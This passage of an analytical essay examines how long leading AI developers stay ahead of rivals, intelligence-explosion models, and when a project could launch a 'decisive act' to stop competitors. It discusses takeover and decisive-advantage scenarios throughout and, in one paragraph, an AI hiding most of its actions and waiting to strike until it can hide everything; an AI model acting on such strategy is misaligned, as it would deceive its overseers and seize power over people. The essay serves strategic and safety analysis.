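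Chow reported in July 2026 in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. For Kimi K3, a lead of weeks matches the Intelligence Index but not Epoch's index. The safest reading is that the lead fell from perhaps years to well under one year early in the period and has since ranged between about four and eight months, with no good evidence that it is about to vanish.

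The lag also differs by skill, and a project trying to stop its rivals may need only a few skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the code that runs websites inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models used an average of 20 of these flaws to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the American models got past step 28 on average. The institutes called these results preliminary, and they had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities. A model can evidently be a week or two behind in office work but much further behind in breaking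 into computers.

China also has an unusually large number of AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. One is Meituan, a food-delivery business, which trained its model entirely on Chinese chips. A lead over a group of developers is measured against the fastest of them, and nobody can be sure in advance which one that will be. DeepSeek, for example, began as a side project at a hedge fund. An actor that planned to stop the two or three best-known Chinese laboratories could still lose to one it had not considered.

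### The leading American laboratories

First place on the Intelligence Index changed hands repeatedly in autumn 2026. Anthropic held it on September 1 with Claude Fable 5.1 (24/7 Wall St., *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more*, 2026). It led again on October 27 with Claude Opus 5.5, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day Google took a one-point lead with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic regained first place in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, was its fourth in seven weeks. It scored 61 and came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

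Google's return also shows that public releases can be a misleading guide to a developer's progress. For more than seven months, Google released no new model above its smaller Flash class. In July, scaling01's trend lines showed Google behind the Chinese laboratories and with poor prospects. Eleven weeks later, Google released a model that scored 23 points above its last large one and drew level with GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google had presumably been improving its models during that time, but a rival planning around the July figures would have believed it was months ahead.

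Rankings cover only the models that companies let others test, but research results give some evidence about the rest. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, can't be solved in less than exponential time. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16. In December, both companies reported that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

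If one company had been a year ahead in this sort of research, it should have had the answer about a year before the other, unless it hadn't tried. The coincidence is therefore evidence against a long hidden lead, at least in mathematics, but it is weaker than it looks. Laboratories pick from the same list of famous problems, and a rumor that one is about to be solved could persuade a rival to spend more on it. Two models can also solve the same problem even though one of them could have solved a much harder one. And people remember discoveries made by two companies at once more readily than results that only one company got.

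Still, the rankings and the coincidences both suggest short leads. In the worked example of a decisive act, the physical and political steps alone took six and a half months, and nothing in the public record suggests that any of these three companies is that far ahead of the other two. A government that could direct all three would no longer have to stay ahead of any of them, and its lead would be measured against China.

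### Unreleased models and other hidden advantages

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Company documentation found by scaling01 shows that staff had been able to use a model of that name since February 24, six weeks earlier, though it may not have been the final version. The public didn't get a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, until June 9, 105 days after the staff did. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind at its release if the lag is counted from Fable 5's release, or 280 days if it is counted from February 24.

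Followers hold models back too, so the correction isn't simply the leader's delay:

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the leader uses each model privately for 105 days before release and Moonshot does so for 30, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 52-day lag at launch becomes 127 days. The 30-day figure is invented, because nobody outside Moonshot knows the real one. scaling01 guesses that American companies test more thoroughly for safety, which might add a month. scaling01 also guesses that in mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back finished models because they were unsure what the government would let them release. Both companies released stronger models by the end of September.

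The correction is probably smaller between American companies, because all of them hold models back, but it could still matter a lot. If two companies' releases are three weeks apart and the company ahead holds its models back two months longer than the other, its actual lead is nearly four times what it seems.

A company can also spend more on each task it gives a model than its customers do. The same model can gain 23 points from ten times the spending, so a laboratory that gives its own researchers the most expensive settings has abilities that few outsiders would pay for. A company with more chips can also run more copies at once. Measuring a lead in days leaves out both advantages.

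Unpublished methods are harder to assess. According to Cloutier and colleagues, each era began with research inside one company that others eventually reverse-engineered. But those rivals had a product they could use as a starting point. If the company had kept the product to itself, they might not have known there was anything to look for.

### How leads leak

Publication is the oldest way that AI ideas spread between developers. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that this now takes months or weeks, because researchers publish their methods and release models that anyone can inspect. It adds that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. A follower a year behind can therefore match the leader's earlier performance with about a third of the computing power. This helps explain why followers with far fewer chips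 stay close, though it doesn't put them ahead. The same article estimates that the largest American technology companies spend about five times as much on AI as their Chinese counterparts.

Stolen or leaked weights are worse for the leader, because whoever obtains them skips both the research and the training. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers built improved and more compact versions within weeks. LLaMA was small enough for hobbyists to run, but a thief who took a frontier model today would need a data center to use it at scale. Theft by a state or a large company would therefore shrink the lead far more than theft by a criminal gang.

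Employees who move to a rival developer bring knowledge of what worked and, just as usefully, what failed. This saves the rival months of experiments, but it still has to do its own training. Such moves probably matter most between American companies, which recruit from the same pool, and seem to explain less of China's progress. According to an analysis cited in the Modern War Institute article, nearly all of the roughly 200 people behind DeepSeek-R1 had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied nowhere else.

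The remaining channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one or uses the stronger one to grade its model's answers. Anthropic has said several times that it traced such efforts to Chinese laboratories. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index between August and October 2025, and suggested distillation as one cause. Other explanations include tuning models to the index and the fact that catching up is easier than going first. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes.

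Distillation might explain why the lags are uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. This could happen because the public versions of American models refuse many such requests, leaving a follower few good examples to learn from. If so, safeguards meant to stop criminals also lengthen the lead in the most dangerous skills.

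A company can prevent distillation by keeping a model internal, so that rivals can't train on its outputs. It gives up the revenue from selling access, and it can still lose its advantage through theft or departing staff. The models that would matter most for a decisive act are therefore those whose lead is hardest for outsiders to measure and slowest for rivals to close.

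## How the speed of progress changes what a lead is worth

The leads between AI developers since 2023 have mostly come to weeks or months. To see what such a lead is worth at different speeds, multiply it by the pace of progress:

capability gap = lead × pace

The pace is a multiple of some reference pace, and the gap comes out in months or years of progress at the reference pace. With average progress between 2020 and 2024 as the reference, a three-month lead produces these gaps:

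| Pace | Capability gap | Leader's effective compute, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 2× | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 9× | 2.25 years | about 180 times |
| 30× | 7.5 years | about 30 million times |

Effective compute is the computing power that goes into an AI, adjusted for how efficiently its software uses that power. The last column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold with each year of progress, the recent rate given in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI.

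OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2, which produced mostly incoherent text, to ChatGPT, and another three to get to its o3 reasoning model. A gap of 2.25 years is three-quarters of the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and a gap of 7.5 years is larger than the distance from GPT-2 to o3. If the pace changes, the gap depends on the leader's average pace over the last three months, because the gap is the progress the leader has made since it was where the follower is now.

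A faster pace makes the leader stronger but doesn't give it more time. The follower still reaches each level three months later, so the leader has each new ability to itself for three months at any pace. Suppose the leader makes ten years of progress in four months and then runs out of improvements. The gap grows to 7.5 years of progress, stays there for a month and disappears over the next three. It is larger than five years for only about three months, while the steps that AI couldn't easily speed up in the earlier worked example of a decisive act took six and a half months. A larger gap would help that leader mainly by making possible a different plan with less to manufacture and fewer people to persuade.

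### The software intelligence explosion

The usual explanation of how progress could reach nine or thirty times its recent pace is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model.

AI research needs both thinking and experiments. Today people do most of the thinking, and chips run the experiments. Once AI can do all the thinking, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. These AI researchers improve the software further, and the cycle repeats. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later improvements take more work.

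Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though the number of AIs grows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two AIs write those in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. An endless series of such doublings would be over within eight months, though in reality software would reach some physical limit first.

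The outcome depends on the returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. In this simple model, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the example, *r* is about 0.63 when progress fizzles and about 1.7 when it explodes.

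Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought says this is roughly comparable to the yearly gains of the early 2020s from software, chips and spending combined. These gains, however, would start from an AI that can already do all AI research.

### Forethought's estimates

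In August 2025, Forethought estimated how much progress such a process would compress into a short time. The estimates apply only if a developer has AI that fully automates AI research, meaning here that the developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast.

| Progress at the earlier pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
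|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress in four months is an average of nine times the reference pace, and ten years in four months is thirty times. If AI fully automates research and the leader stays three months ahead throughout, these figures imply about a 40% chance that the lead is worth at least 2.25 years of progress at the reference pace, and about a 10% chance that it is worth at least 7.5 years.

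The simulation has three main inputs, and Forethought drew each from a wide range:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- The returns parameter starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls as software approaches its limit.
- That limit is 6 to 16 years of progress away.

At the median values, the initial jump in speed matters much more than the feedback loop. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power, so software alone has to make six years' worth of software progress to match three years of total progress. At eight times the old speed, that takes nine months without any further acceleration. The feedback loop would add little, since the model allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and at its median values each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than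 the one before.

Fitting ten years of progress into one is much harder. Software progress would have to average twenty times its old speed, and ten years of improvements would have to remain. In 40% of the range that Forethought considered, software reaches its limit before that point.

The inputs are uncertain. One source for the initial jump was a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the total speed-up ran from 2 to 20 times. Their average was 5 when they gave a single figure and 14 when they estimated the parts separately. The figure for *r* starts from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research. Forethought doubled this because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and raised it again for improvements that come after training. It then reduced the figure several times, mostly because the number of chips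 is fixed, and arrived at 1.2. If the adjustment for capability were 1.5 instead of 2, the same steps would give about 0.9, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

Some assumptions probably make the estimates too low. For example, the simulation holds the number of chips constant, but a real developer would probably keep adding more. Others make them too high. Weaker AI will have used up some of the easy improvements before AI fully automates research, though Forethought got broadly similar results when it modeled a gradual build-up. For a decisive act, the most important assumption is that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or make them safe. A leader that does pause, as the time budget for an act requires, would progress more slowly than estimated.

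### The experiment bottleneck

A company could have millions of AI researchers and too few chips to test their ideas. Whether this shortage would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can keep replacing compute, for instance through smaller or better-chosen experiments. If it is below 1, more thinking helps less and less, until progress depends almost entirely on the number of chips. Forethought's simulation sets the elasticity to 1.

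In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily thinking can replace compute in AI research. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. When they measured the total amount of compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that thinking could easily replace it. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity fell to about zero, meaning that no amount of thinking could replace such an experiment.

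Neither result is strong evidence. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company spent on research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant across companies and years, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

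Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI researchers could get around the compute bottleneck. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so many large experiments may be unnecessary. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but only if experiments stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on the most capable models, better algorithms will also make those models more demanding, and the number of possible tests will stay the same.

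Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in software efficiency might come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, researchers couldn't keep getting those gains on a fixed stock of chips. But the article also argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

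Training time could also slow progress, since a large model takes months to train. Developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In Forethought's example, they use a thirtyfold gain to train three times as fast and put the remaining tenfold gain toward a better model. Training time would then delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, but even a two-month delay matters when the leader is only three months ahead.

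A newer estimate by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the returns parameter into capability, or how many research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, or how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more work. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely above 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations.

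Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not the ones that run experiments, so its 49% estimate is too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck. The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Anyone planning around a lead, long or short, should treat an explosion as a real possibility but not assume it will happen.

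### Kokotajlo's argument from history

A project might gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from Paul Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. It puts the chance that a single project could still gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

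Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. A fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. Germany as it was in 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, a three-year lead is worth as much as a thirty-year lead was before. If it becomes 100 times as fast, a lead of less than four months is enough.

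This calculation uses the same multiplication as the table for a three-month lead, but its reference pace is that of the Industrial Revolution, which was much slower than AI progress in the early 2020s. A hundredfold speedup therefore represents much less progress. The American lead over China, roughly four to eight months, would be long enough only near the top of Christiano's range.

Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get so far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. In a simple model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets progresses slightly faster than any other single project, so it gains secrets faster and pulls further ahead. If technology advanced faster, spies and disloyal employees wouldn't speed up to match, because they would still be people working in ordinary institutions. Even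 with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years to end the American nuclear monopoly.

A commenter objected to the German example on the grounds that the Germany of 1939 relied on trade and supplies that didn't exist in 1910. The steel and fuel industries of 1910 were too small to keep its army going, and its tanks would have run out of fuel before they finished conquering Europe. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany could have reorganized its economy within a year or two, but later conceded that the commenter might be right. The commenter also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat even though it was overwhelmingly stronger than its opponents, whose serious weapons mostly dated from a war that had ended in 1989.

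The fuel problem comes partly from how the thought experiment is set up, since a country that was really thirty years ahead would have built its own fuel industry. But an AI developer whose software improved by decades within months could face a similar problem, because it might have designs for machines that no existing factory can make. Afghanistan is a more troubling example for someone planning a decisive act, because the stronger side had its supplies and still couldn't get the lasting political result it wanted.

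### Whether the lead stays constant

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in the argument about keeping a lead. The mistake was to treat a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. When everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secrets to stay the same number of months ahead.

Kokotajlo explained this with two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A lead in AI behaves the same way if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks dramatically. Public discoveries have the same effect on AI projects as the wind has on the cars.

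For example, suppose the leader's secrets are worth three months of progress at the reference pace, and public discoveries then make everyone nine times as fast. The follower now needs only about ten days to make that progress, so the lead in time shrinks to a ninth while the gap in progress stays the same. The gap would reach 2.25 years of progress at the reference pace only if the follower had to make the same improvements by itself and took three months to do so.

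Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of four months to three years would be decisive if a project could keep it, and that leads of that size were fairly common. Kokotajlo thought a company that did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years might keep one.

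The value of a lead depends heavily on where the acceleration comes from. In a software intelligence explosion, it comes from AIs working inside one company, which doesn't have to publish what they find, so each company's rate of progress depends mostly on its own AIs. If the leader sells access to its best AI, however, followers can use it for their own research and share some of the acceleration. An open-weight model with similar research abilities would have the same effect.

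The lead can also grow if the follower has fewer chips. A follower that progresses at only 80% of the leader's speed needs twelve and a half months to make the progress the leader makes in ten, which adds two and a half months to the lead. Theft can shrink the lead, but a stolen model soon becomes outdated. If spies need a month to steal a model and get it running, the follower is still a month behind. At nine times the reference pace, the leader makes nine months' worth of ordinary progress in that month. Theft at human speed would therefore close less of the gap during a fast takeoff than it does today, unless the thief can use the stolen AI to speed up its own research.

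### When an early advantage keeps growing

Over a longer period, a lead in AI could also make a country richer, and it could spend the money on getting further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), written for RAND, models this with a leading and a following bloc and tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when these gaps keep widening by themselves and the follower can't realistically restore the balance.

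In the simplest case, chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly. Let *x* be the gap in technology and *z* the gap in use. Once the initial head start is over, they change at these yearly rates:

change in *x* = *ax* + *bz*

change in *z* = *cx* + *dz*

The values *a* and *d* show what each gap does by itself. They are negative if copying and imitation close it. The value *b* is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and *c* is how much better technology encourages wider use. The two blocs converge if

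*a* + *d* < 0 and *ad* > *bc*

Suppose copying alone would shrink each gap by about 20% a year, so that *a* and *d* are both −0.2 and *ad* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, then *bc* is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, *bc* is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though the follower copies just as fast. When *a* is positive, better AI directly speeds up the leader's next advance, as in an intelligence explosion, and the gaps widen whatever the follower copies.

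A shortage of chips at first slows the leader down, because it can't use its AI as widely as it would like. But the leader can spend its extra income on more chips, use more AI and learn more from it. If *m* is how strongly extra income raises hardware investment and *h* is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself, one condition for divergence is

*bm* > *a*(*h* + *m*)

With *a* and *h* at −0.2 and *m* at 0.05, the gaps widen only if *b* is above 0.6. Doubling *m* to 0.1 lowers that threshold to 0.2. In Sytsma's model, an *m* of 0.1 corresponds to extra investment of about a tenth of national income each year, comparable to a wartime effort.

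Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in about 20% of them, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made the outcome more extreme. With quick investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within twenty years in 46% of the simulations with a three-month head start, and in 62% of those with a two-year head start. But divergence was often mild. When the gap was widening but didn't reach that threshold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

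These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they aren't real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60% of the simulations had an intelligence explosion built in, and those produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The upper end of that range came from Forethought's work on software progress, so the results don't independently confirm that work. The ranges for *b* and *c* aren't based on any data. The more useful finding is that the leader still became a hundred times as rich in 82 simulations without an explosion, nearly always by reinvesting in hardware.

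The follower's chances of preventing a large gap also depend on whether an intelligence explosion is driving it. In another set of simulations, the follower responded once the leader was five times as rich, by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier helped in both scenarios.

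In the model, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, even with an intelligence explosion. That is longer than most decisive acts would take, and a company three months ahead couldn't wait for economic growth to give it an advantage. The model is more relevant to a gradual process, which may take decades and depends on several powers staying strong enough to bargain with one another. It assumes that AI can replace all human labor and that developers can control the AI.

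### Holding technology back

A leader can lose part of its future advantage by introducing a new weapon, because rivals can then copy it. *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (Blanken and Lepore, 2011) models states that can introduce a new weapon, copy their rivals or drop out of the contest. In the model, a state with a large lead should sometimes keep a new technology in reserve and release it only to beat something a rival has just built. The idea goes back to the British admiral Jackie Fisher, who called it "plunging".

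An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to risk distillation by selling access to its best model. A decisive act could reveal even more, since it would show every surviving rival what the leader's AI can do and which defenses failed. If the act has to hold rivals back for a decade or longer, the leader needs other advantages that it hasn't revealed.

Keeping a technology secret works only until followers develop it themselves. A navy with a ten-year lead could leave a new warship design unbuilt for years, but an AI developer with a three-month lead can hold a new ability in reserve for at most three months before a follower has it too.

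## Why continuous progress may leave no clear moment to act

A leader that has a new ability to itself for three months also has to recognize in time that it should use it. This may be very hard if AI improves smoothly. The argument has four premises:

1. If progress is continuous, the runner-up is always nearly as capable as the leader.
2. The ability to stop every rival arrives by degrees. An AI that might manage it comes before one that probably could, with no sharp line between them.
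3. Each step looks either too early, because the AI may fail, or already contested, because a rival can resist.
4. No event tells the leader, or the people who oversee it, that the time has come.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful for making money and fighting wars. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on an AI that would only transform it, and the profits would almost certainly have justified the cost. A rival could also have bought a large military advantage earlier and used it to seize the developer's property.

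Christiano inferred that a group using its AI only in very restricted ways won't be able to take any pivotal action, because others will have AI nearly as good. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on this debate, reconstructs his reasoning as being that the runners-up can fight back fairly effectively and soon reach the leader's current level. The notes add that even Christiano would presumably expect a single winner if someone dropped a self-improving AI into a world that had nothing like it. His conclusion therefore depends on the leader having capable rivals, which continuity alone doesn't guarantee.

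*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the EA Forum, contrasts AI with the first atomic bomb, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere, and with CERN's particle collider. Both involved a definite step that nobody had taken before, and scientists took the fears seriously enough to investigate them. If a danger grows slowly, researchers are more likely to take each small step without careful evaluation, and every step that goes well makes the people who still worry look alarmist. The essay acknowledges that two cases are very limited evidence.

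Someone who reaches a conclusion over several months can't easily name the day on which it became right to act. For example, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers must slow down. He had become convinced of this "over the last few months", partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

### Three possible triggers

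A leader could try to solve the problem by choosing a trigger in advance. In this example with invented numbers, it considers three:

- In month 0, its AI scores 90% on a hard benchmark.
- In month 5, measurements show that AI has doubled the speed of its research.
- In month 9, its AI shows a dangerous ability for the first time, by taking over a well-defended network without help.

The AI also becomes capable of the decisive act in month 9. The follower is five months behind, so it will have a dangerous AI in month 14. Planning and building take five months and can start before the AI is ready. Making the AI trustworthy takes three months and can't start until month 9, and the act then needs one month to take effect. (The earlier worked example gives roughly these times if AI doubles the speed of the thinking and software.)

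| Trigger | Preparations start | Equipment ready | Act complete | Compared with the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 13 | 1 month before |
| Research speedup | Month 5 | Month 10 | Month 13 | 1 month before |
| Dangerous ability | Month 9 | Month 14 | Month 15 | 1 month after |

If the leader starts preparing when it sees the benchmark score, it must wait nine months for an AI that could do the job. The equipment sits unused from month 5 to month 12, and rivals may discover it during that time. If progress stalls, the leader will have frightened everyone for nothing. The score may also be a poor measure of ability, since developers tune their models to well-known tests.

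The research speedup looks like the best choice because it leads to the same finishing date with five fewer months of exposure. But the leader can know this only in hindsight. If it waits three months to confirm that the speedup is real, it starts in month 8 and finishes in month 14, just as the follower catches up.

It isn't clear that anyone could measure the speedup in AI research. In a written debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano proposed counting research as twice as fast when its total output doubles, given whatever bottlenecks occur in practice. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors, and what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously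 relevant to anything important.

Waiting for the dangerous ability to appear gives the leader the strongest evidence, but in this example it also makes the act fail. The leader may also be watching for the wrong ability. Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter, that AI will gain abilities in ways people had not considered. The warning came the week American agencies and technology companies urged a rapid switch to new cryptography.

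The size of the lead matters more than the choice of trigger. If the follower is four months behind, it catches up in month 13, and even a leader that acts on the earliest trigger only ties. If the follower is seven months behind, all three triggers work. The measured American lead over China has ranged from about four to eight months, so a leader relying on that measurement couldn't tell which case it was in.

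One way to decide when to act is to compare the harm from acting too early with the harm from acting too late. If there is a one-in-ten chance that waiting leads to a catastrophe that an early start would prevent, an early start is justified as long as it does less than a tenth of the harm the catastrophe would do. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, makes a similar argument for stopping AI development: the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating too little, and a society that stopped would probably start again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees, arguing that a pause would probably bring an AI winter because investment depends on momentum, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

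Grace's argument supports a pause better than it supports a decisive act. A government can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't take back an attack on another country's data centers. Acting early therefore needs much stronger justification when the plan is to disable rivals by force.

### Smooth inputs and abrupt abilities

In the same debate, Yudkowsky's main objection was that a small, smooth change in a technology can abruptly change what it does. His example was the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction. Each neutron in a pile leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, so the number of neutrons is multiplied by *k*^*n* after *n* generations. Over 10,000 generations, the number shrinks about 22,000-fold if *k* is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. An almost critical pile existed an hour before the critical one, but its existence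 made no practical difference.

Yudkowsky thought that *Takeoff speeds* kept relying on the intuition that something with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what human brains have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. He added that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

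Some thresholds come from strategy rather than technology. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it strikes. Its operators also have a reason to keep quiet if their system is almost good enough to save the world, because a demonstration would attract unwelcome attention and save nobody. Outsiders would then see very little until the ability was complete, even if it had grown smoothly inside the company.

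Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that usefulness should rise more steadily in AI because developers select for it, which evolution never did. He also expected jumps mainly where people had spent little money, as with computer Go before DeepMind assembled a large team. He thought the industry would have invested trillions of dollars by the time of AGI, leaving few cheap jumps.

The historical record mostly supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Large jumps are extremely rare by that measure, and AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect one around AGI, though it considers the question open. Christiano himself counts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, which weakens the record as evidence that a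 single project could not suddenly gain a decisive weapon.

An abrupt ability would give the leader power its rivals lacked, but it might come without warning. Someone who can measure *k* knows how close a nuclear pile is to the threshold. The nearest equivalent for AI is the returns parameter *r*. Software progress accelerates by itself only if *r* exceeds 1, and plausible estimates fall on both sides of 1. The leader would probably learn it had crossed the threshold by seeing its own research speed up. If it began preparing only then, it would be relying on the second trigger in the example, with the same doubts about whether the measurement was accurate.

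### The narrow-window argument

Yudkowsky has also argued that AI is unlikely to progress at a pace people can follow once it starts improving itself. Issawiki's *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects his statements on this. In his view, progress either peters out because each improvement yields too little further improvement, or explodes because each yields more than enough. AI would pass through what he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole" only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. He compares a pace people can follow to livable temperatures, which seem normal to us but are rare in the universe. He wrote that AI was roughly as good as the best human Go players for about one week.

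In the simple model of a software intelligence explosion, the range of *r* that keeps progress at a roughly steady pace could be narrow. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, the tenth takes between three months and a year only if *r* stays between 0.9 and about 1.13. Forethought considered starting values from 0.4 to 3.6, so most of its range lies outside these limits.

Even if people miss the window, the explosion would still take time. If *r* is 1.7, each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. The first four take about sixteen months, and an endless series of doublings would take two years. People would have more than a year to notice the acceleration, though the later they noticed, the less time they would have to respond.

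Christiano instead asked when AI overtakes human researchers. People are already improving AI, and AI becomes the main source of improvement when its contribution matches theirs. At that point it is about as fast as they are, so takeoff begins near human speed without requiring a coincidence. He compared the alternative to predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast, when in his view the obvious prediction is that it overtakes biological evolution once it is equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution, and neither persuaded the other.

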